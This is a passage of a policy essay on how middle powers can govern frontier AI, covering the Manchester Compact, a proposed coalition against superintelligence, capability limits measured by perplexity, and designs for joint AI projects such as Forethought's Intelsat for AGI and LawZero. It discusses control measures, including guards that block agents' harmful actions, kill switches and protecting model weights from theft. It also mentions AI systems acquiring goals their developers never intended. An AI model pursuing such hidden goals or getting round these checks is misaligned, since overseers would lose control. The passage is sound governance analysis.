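Britain did not sign either. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he wanted to be an "honest broker" and would bring the Norwegian proposal into Britain's plans for the G20. On 30 November he set out those plans, which he calls the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

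- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

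Some guardrails need less agreement than others. A group of middle powers could introduce incident reporting and independent checks through their own markets next year. Nobody can yet deliver the first guardrail for very advanced systems, even if governments agree to it, because it depends on research that has not succeeded. As announced, the Compact does not limit capability or penalize violations. The G20 works by consensus, so one member can block or weaken the text. Burnham admits that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

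Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board. Earlier that year, Chatham House (2026) judged that coordination was close to impossible because both countries put national advantage first. It advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change the two countries' minds. This advice is useful for a middle power, which can write the rules, train the inspectors and agree the tests now, so that a complete proposal is ready when an accident makes Washington or Beijing willing to consider it.

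Companies have been easier to sign up. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined President Macron's Paris Call in November and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. The French group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### A coalition to stop superintelligence

A group of researchers has drafted a much tougher agreement, which middle powers could start without the United States or China. Members would commit to a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider pursued dangerous research, members would respond together in steps fixed beforehand, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members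 could claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. Together, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would meet the economic condition, with more than a quarter of world output. But they have less than a tenth of the world's population, so they would also need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Those governments would want to know what they gain from giving up cheap American and Chinese AI.

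The researchers reason that each new member makes staying out more harmful, until one superpower joins and leaves the other isolated. The early members would suffer most. They would lose their AI suppliers at once, while American and Chinese companies would lose customers but keep their home markets. The plan also relies on chokepoints, so it shares the problem that few states could withstand retaliation. The researchers acknowledge that timing is critical, because a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may accept any temporary loss. At that point the only remaining threat is force, and acting on a right of self-defence against a research programme could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

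The more modest parts of the plan are easier to defend. Members could agree now on which kinds of research they consider intolerable and how they would respond to it, without imposing an embargo yet. That would at least remove the uncertainty about what would provoke them.

### Limits on capability, and how to measure them

On the same day as Burnham's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the reasoning is that a system far beyond human understanding might also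 be beyond human control, even if it behaved perfectly.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage, record the probability it assigned to each word that came next, and take the geometric mean. Perplexity is 1 divided by that mean. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four words equal probability each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a minimum that no developer could go below without permission.

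A limit on perplexity would be weak on its own. Training on practice tasks can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text, so developers that reached the limit could do more of that training. A developer could also adjust a finished model to predict slightly worse and stay within the limit.

A state without a frontier model could help find a better measure. The companies have the data, but each has a stake in which measure is chosen. Britain's institute tests models from several of them. It could measure the models' perplexity on texts that no developer has seen, and their performance on long tasks that the institute keeps secret. If a model kept improving on the tasks while its perplexity stayed the same, a limit on perplexity would not be enough.

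### Who gets a hearing

Companies evidently listen to governments that have no frontier model. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before announcing the Compact. The White House is less receptive, but having strong models may not change that. China has many, and the US responded to its cooperation body by drafting a letter warning partners away from it. An ally with its own frontier project might be better received, but Washington would also worry about a new competitor.

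Abstaining makes a state more credible in one respect when it argues for a limit on AI development. If a limit paused the leaders for a year, a project one year behind could catch up. A coalition building its own model would therefore appear to want the limit for that reason, and if it did catch up, there would be one more competitor when the limit loosened. A state that has promised not to build a frontier model gains no such advantage.

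American officials can reply that a country that could never have afforded a frontier model gives up nothing by not building one. The best answer is to make some other sacrifice. A middle power could open its data centres to inspectors before anyone else does, pay for the testing, and tell its voters that a limit would delay the AI they buy.

Dependence on access can also keep a government quiet. Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, said that special access to American models was partly why Britain would want to stay "in lock step with the United States", but urged Burnham to sign the Norwegian and Finnish call anyway. British testers lost their early access to several models the same month, so Britain's restraint did little to protect it. A government that wants both access and a voice should get its access agreement in writing before the argument starts, rather than rely on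 goodwill that it might lose by speaking out.

### How these measures would have worked in June

The June cut-off, when an American order kept Fable 5 off sale until 1 July, tests all four instruments.

| Instrument | On the first day | Before 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Access contracts | A second supplier covers most work | Earlier return for allied testers, if Washington had promised it beforehand |
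| Chokepoints | Nothing | Too slow to hurt, but the EU could have delayed joining Pax Silica |
| Market rules and deployment | Easy switching, where buyers had required it | No effect on the order |
| Joint limits | An agreed way to judge the reported flaw, if Washington had signed one | The same rules for Americans and allies |

No contract with Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 running, because the company had to obey the order. A copy on secure European machines might have kept working, but the order covered foreign users everywhere, so Anthropic would probably have had to withdraw its support. Washington would have had to agree in advance to give notice and exempt testers. Britain asked for an exemption after the order, without success, which suggests that it is better to ask when the American government wants something.

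The EU was in that position when Washington was about to bring it into Pax Silica. It joined in late June, after initial French opposition, while the controls were still in force or only just ending. Brussels could have said it would sign once European customers and testers had the models back. Waiting a few weeks would have done Europe little harm, and Washington could have ended the delay at once by lifting the order. Nobody can say whether this would have worked, but it would have been a far more proportionate response than stopping ASML's exports.

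Rules on switching would have helped firms whose software had moved automatically to Fable 5, and they would also help in a longer cut-off. Deployment alone would have left heavy users worse off if the model had been on sale for three years instead of three days.

A joint agreement is most useful when the concern behind an order is genuine. Officials acted on a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Under a shared procedure, American and allied testers could have examined the model together and applied their decision to users of every nationality. They might have cleared it within days, or agreed that it was unsafe and kept it off for months. A government that signs such an agreement should warn its hospitals and ministries that they could lose access for that long.

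## Building without adding to the danger

If a government still decides to build, alone or with partners, the danger its project adds will depend largely on what its founders decide before they train anything: who owns the project, who can copy its models, how close it comes to the frontier, and what its systems are for.

### National or joint

A government that builds alone can start sooner because it needs funding from only one parliament. A joint project spreads the cost and adds only one competitor to the race, and its partners restrain one another. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a single state can easily restrict access to protect its own advantage, while members of a joint project with differing interests would find a blanket restriction harder to sustain.

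Their blueprint, which Bengio co-wrote, concludes that middle powers could reach the frontier together. Part of the case is weaker now, because it relied on having five European gigafactories by 2027 and the EU opened the tender only in July 2026. Abecassis and colleagues also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That includes people who grew up in Paris or Montreal and now work in California, so the figure shows whom a project could approach but is weak evidence of how many would move.

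Supporters often cite Airbus, which European governments created partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan should follow its example. Airbus succeeded, but the consortium was formed in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. The British government pulled out of the project in 1969 and stayed out for ten years. An AI project would have to catch up much faster and could not do without a major partner for that long.

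The fusion project ITER shows the risk of relying on partners to supply parts. Its members make many of the parts at home and ship them to France, which gives each country's industry some work, but one late part can delay the whole project. In 2006 the members hoped to begin experiments in 2016, and they now plan for 2034. Abecassis and colleagues would accept contributions in kind as well as money. Contributions in kind work for data and staff, but a project that needs all its chips at once should ask for money.

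Partners can also pool computers without pooling data. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes French and British work on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model's weights. But training at many sites is slower and harder for outsiders to monitor, because power meters could detect a secret run only if its chips were tightly synchronised. A project that wants rivals to believe its promises should train at a few declared sites.

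### Public body, company or mixed

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for a public AI body. Its members pay in proportion to national income and have one vote each. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* applies this model to trustworthy AI, with shared resources and freedom for researchers.

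Publishing a powerful AI model could do great harm, for example if someone used it to attack a hospital, whereas publishing particle physics results does little. The Centre for Future Generations therefore includes strict security and tiered access in its later proposal for a European body called RAISE, so that only some researchers can reach the most sensitive work. RAISE would have a central hub with its own research teams and would coordinate networks of researchers elsewhere in Europe.

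A company can pay more and decide faster than a government, but it can also run out of money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that competitors, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release systems quickly, and that companies don't bear all of the harm they cause. A government bears more of that harm, though it also faces pressure from elections.

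In a mixed design, governments own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes this arrangement. As owners, the governments could stop the work by refusing to authorise the next stage. However, a contractor would learn methods that it could use in its own products, which would speed up the race, so the contract should limit what staff can take back to the company's other teams.

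Whichever form the founders choose, they should name the person or body that can halt training and protect that power. Non-profit status alone gives weak protection, since OpenAI began as a non-profit.

### Who can copy the model

Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide how to handle the model's weights. The members could license copies to one another, run the model centrally for everyone, release it openly, or combine these options.

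Open release prevents any member from cutting off another, but it can't be undone. Running the model centrally keeps the number of copies low, but it lets the host country cut off its partners, which is the kind of dependence they joined the project to escape. If each member holds its own copy, no partner can cut it off, but thieves have more targets. If each site had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of a loss from at least one of nine independent sites would be about 17%. A sensible compromise would be to publish small models, license stronger ones to members with secure sites, and require a large majority vote before releasing anything that could help an attacker.

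Model theft matters to every country because a thief can run the model without the owner's safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with safety and governance experts, warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement. A government building mainly for safety should treat this warning as a reason to delay training until its security is ready.

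One way to protect a model's weights from theft is to limit how much data can leave the research site. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. If the site caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to copy the weights, and staff would notice that no answers were getting out. The cap works badly for a popular product. Answering 500 million requests a day at four kilobytes each sends out two terabytes, so a copy of the weights could be hidden in half a day's traffic. A project that serves researchers and a few ministries is therefore easier to protect than one that sells to the public.

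Partners can also split control of the stored weights. Forethought suggests encrypting them so that two-thirds of the founding members must agree to unlock them, for example by dividing the decryption key with Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is a number that any two people can recover together. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person alone learns nothing about the key, but two points determine the line and reveal the number. A more complicated curve can require six people instead of two.

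This protects stored copies, but chips normally need the unlocked weights in memory to run the model, so whoever controls the building could still try to seize the weights. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country a kill switch for the data centres. The author doubts Washington would accept this and mentions a milder version in which each country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

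### How close to the frontier, and for what purpose

Abecassis and colleagues say that a partnership can raise productivity and gain influence without leading the field, but that only models competitive with the frontier would free its members from dependence. Founders therefore have to decide which of these they want. In the race models, a project that stays well behind the top developers adds little pressure, while one that joins them adds a lot. A project can stay behind if its purpose is to provide a fallback or to study how models fail, but not if it is meant to replace the best American systems, and in that case its founders shouldn't tell other governments that it will stay behind.

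The project could also compete on reliability rather than general ability, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest. Industries such as medicine need reliable AI before they can use it widely. Success would put pressure on the leading companies to become more reliable too, which is the kind of competition a safety-minded government wants.

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has gone furthest in this direction. Canada and Germany announced a technology alliance in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September they committed up to CAD 300 million to the lab (LawZero, 2026). That is a little over US$200 million, less than a two-thousandth of Leicht's budget. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million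 backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

LawZero calls its goal-free predictor Scientist AI. Scientist AI will estimate the probability that an action planned by another company's agent would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a set threshold. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says the first working products should appear in 2027. Its writer works at Mila, the Quebec institute where LawZero began, so the date may be optimistic.

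The guard will have to make very few mistakes. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and ten of them would do harm. A guard that catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones would block nine harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, and its users would soon switch it off. To keep false alarms to ten a day, it could stop only one harmless action in 100,000.

In July LawZero published a mathematical safety case for the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the worry behind it, that systems trained to imitate people and achieve results can acquire goals their developers never intended. The mathematics can show that an honest predictor would be safe under certain assumptions, but only experiments can show whether a trained system meets them. Someone could also turn a good predictor into a dangerous agent by writing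 a short program that asks it what each of many possible actions would achieve and then carries out the best one. LawZero's weights may therefore need as much protection as any other developer's.

LawZero's independence also needs protection. It chose non-profit status partly to insulate itself from government pressure. It started with about CAD 40 million from philanthropists, but if Canada and Germany provide the full CAD 300 million, nearly nine-tenths of its money will have come from the two governments. Its board and an advisory council, whose first member is the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, are responsible for guarding its mission. They are also expected to help raise funds, which could make it harder for them to refuse a donor. Canada and Germany could help by fixing several years' payments in advance and promising not to choose the research topics.

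A general model is harder to limit to defensive uses. A system that finds software flaws so their owners can fix them can find the same flaws for an attacker, so whether the project is defensive would depend on who gets access.

### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

Of the designs here, Forethought's is the most detailed and the only one meant to replace the race rather than join it. Forethought based it on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites from 1964. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, at lower cost.

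The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would not train any AI with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved and could check that the system wasn't learning to automate AI research. Countries that accepted the limit without joining would get cheap access and a share of the profits, and those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

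| Holder | Share of ownership | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that keep the rules | 10% | For members |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. But if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the first condition by itself. The founders' agreement would then be the smaller members' only protection, and Forethought's draft treaty leaves that condition out. The list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run, so the American majority could decide when to do either, except where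 a jointly agreed scaling policy said otherwise. A middle power should ask for both gaps to be closed before it signs.

Intelsat began under a temporary agreement, with the American member holding about 61%. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%. Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent version due within five years of AGI or by 2045. Other countries could bargain with Washington over satellites because they owned ground stations and bought the service. They might have far less to bargain with once a project under American control had built superintelligence, so they should settle the permanent rules before then.

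Forethought published the proposal as unfinished work. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may solve more of the safety problem than the author once expected.

| Design | Who decides | What it builds | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, with an American majority | AGI, then superintelligence | Replaces members' other frontier projects |
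| Oxford blueprint | Middle powers, with voting rules undecided | Models at or near the frontier | Adds a competitor |
| Airbus | Industrial partners with state support | Commercial products | Adds a competitor |
| CERN | Member states, with one vote each | Shared research | Small, unless others scale up its findings |
| LawZero | A non-profit board, with mostly public money | Guards for other systems | Small, and may make rivals safer |

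### Promises that rivals might believe

Only Forethought's design limits what other developers do. The other designs need separate promises, and rivals will judge those promises by what they can check.

| Promise | Easy to doubt | Easier to believe |
|---|---|---|
| A capability ceiling | An intention to stay behind the frontier | A cluster too small for a frontier run, with outside meters |
| Stopping if others stop | A pledge to pause when it seems right | A named trigger, a deadline in days and a fund to cover the pause |
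| Sharing safety results | A general policy of openness | Fixed publication dates and a share of compute that auditors can count |
| Outside inspection | Reviewers whom the project picks | Inspectors whom rivals help to choose, free to publish |

A ceiling can be relative or absolute. A project could promise never to train a model within seven points of the best public one on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about six months at the current pace. That would keep it from taking the lead, but the ceiling would rise as rivals released better models, so it would not limit how dangerous the project's own models became. A fixed limit on training compute would not rise. Under the same assumptions as in the inspection example, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 700 million chip-hours. Europe's new research lab would need seven years' allowance for such a run, while Leicht's three million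 chips could finish it in about ten days. Because large clusters are hard to hide, having only a small one is fairly strong evidence that a project is staying under the limit.

The promise to stop needs a clearer trigger than the one in OpenAI's charter, which left OpenAI to judge when another project was careful enough and close enough to AGI to deserve its help. A better clause would name the developers whose pause would trigger the promise, specify who confirms that they have paused, and require the project to stop within, for example, 30 days. The founders should also set aside money for the pause. Leicht's staff budget averages about $16 billion a year, and without a reserve that size, the managers of a paused project would soon ask ministers to let them restart.

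Rivals may trust the present government but not the next one, because a new parliament can repeal a law. A deposit that members would lose if they broke the rules would help a little. If the members lodged $20 billion with a neutral party and inspectors had an 80% chance of detecting a breach, the expected loss from cheating would be $16 billion. That would deter small violations, but hardly a coalition that had spent $600 billion and saw a chance to take the lead.

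Sharing control with outsiders is a stronger commitment. Six members could give three non-members shares of the key to the weights and require seven of the nine holders to unlock them, so the members could never unlock them alone. Inspectors would have to be on site during training to make sure nobody kept an unencrypted copy. Few ministers would accept this for a model meant to guarantee their country's independence, and rivals would learn a good deal about the project's purpose from that reluctance.

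Sharing safety results is the easiest of these promises to keep, though some results also make models more useful and could speed up rivals. The project should publish faults, accidents and testing methods quickly. It would also need to review risky papers and reserve a share of compute for safety, two safeguards that also suit Europe's new lab. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* includes a plan for directing automated researchers towards safety as well as capability, which will matter more as agents do more of the research.

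### Early signs of failure

| Failure | Early sign | Response to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Staff win exemptions from security rules, or more data leaves a site without more users | Halt new training until outside testers have tried to break in |
| Safety goals dropped | Tests get shorter while launch dates hold, or safety staff leave | The safety head can delay a launch and report directly to parliaments |
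| Partners defecting | A member pays late, keeps back staff, or plans its own large run | Late payers lose votes and access, and a set procedure covers departures |
| Money without results | Officials redefine the target or make ministries use the product | Funding ends if the project misses a dated target |
| Power gathered in few hands | Leaders invoke emergencies, or the board learns of decisions afterwards | Logs of who used the strongest models, open to courts and every member |

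Safety goals can disappear without anyone announcing a change. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, and it disbanded the team less than a year later. A public project should therefore report each month how much compute its safety teams used, not just how much they were budgeted.

A project's failure to deliver is hard to spot because officials can change how success is measured. Leicht proposes setting a maximum lag in advance for a fallback, and the same rule would help here if an outside institute measured the lag. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a failed project's staff, data and infrastructure would remain useful, and a government could turn a failed frontier project into a research lab. It should plan for that at the start, before anyone's career depends on denying the failure.

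Some of these signs conflict. Strict security means fewer people know what the project is doing, which makes theft harder but also makes it easier to abuse power. That is a reason to give a few judges and members of parliament full clearance from the start.

### One project or several

People who accept that a joint project could be safe still disagree about whether there should be only one. Forethought's author thinks most of the benefit comes from at least a brief monopoly on AGI, combined with rules that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A lone developer could pause for a few months at a dangerous point without being overtaken, and one set of weights would be easier to secure. A coalition should also be less likely than a single government to abuse AGI, since each member fears domination by the others.

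The opposing worry is that if a single project went wrong, nobody outside it could resist. Bengio's proposal for several allied labs, each able to defend against the others' failures, answers that worry. Regulated private companies would also spread power more widely, as Forethought concedes, and would probably innovate more.

Whether one AI project is safer than several depends on how likely accidents are compared with a coup by insiders. Let a be the chance that any one project loses control of its AI, and b the chance that the people running a lone project abuse their power. Assume that three projects would completely prevent each other's abuses, which favours the case for several. Then one project is safer than three if (1 − a)(1 − b) > (1 − a)³, which simplifies to b < 1 − (1 − a)². When a is 10%, one project is safer if the chance of abuse is under 19%. If racing raised each of the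 three projects' chance of an accident to 15%, while a lone project's stayed at 10%, the limit would rise to about 32%.

The argument for a single project also depends on there being no rival project. Forethought would invite China to join later but doesn't expect Washington to accept it as a founder. If China stayed outside, it might race harder or threaten force, a reaction that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also expects of states left out of an American-led project. Forethought's project would also fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over how it arrives. If a rival stayed close behind, members would have sped up the race without gaining the freedom to pause.

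A project under the United Nations would leave fewer countries out and have more legitimacy. But Forethought thinks it would be less feasible, more open to concessions to authoritarian states and more likely to get stuck in the Security Council.

Governments could also limit all developers first and build together later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines a global project as one condition for relaxing such limits, with other developers still under the original restrictions. The project could then balance capability against safety research without a competitor close behind. It would need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and if it succeeded, it could become more powerful than any signatory state.

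A middle power cannot create either kind of monopoly, since both depend on the United States, and a worldwide one also depends on China. A new project among middle powers would add to the several that already exist. Its members could agree in its founding treaty to merge it into a wider project or close it if the United States and China accept a common limit. The treaty could also name the people who would decide whether that condition had been met.
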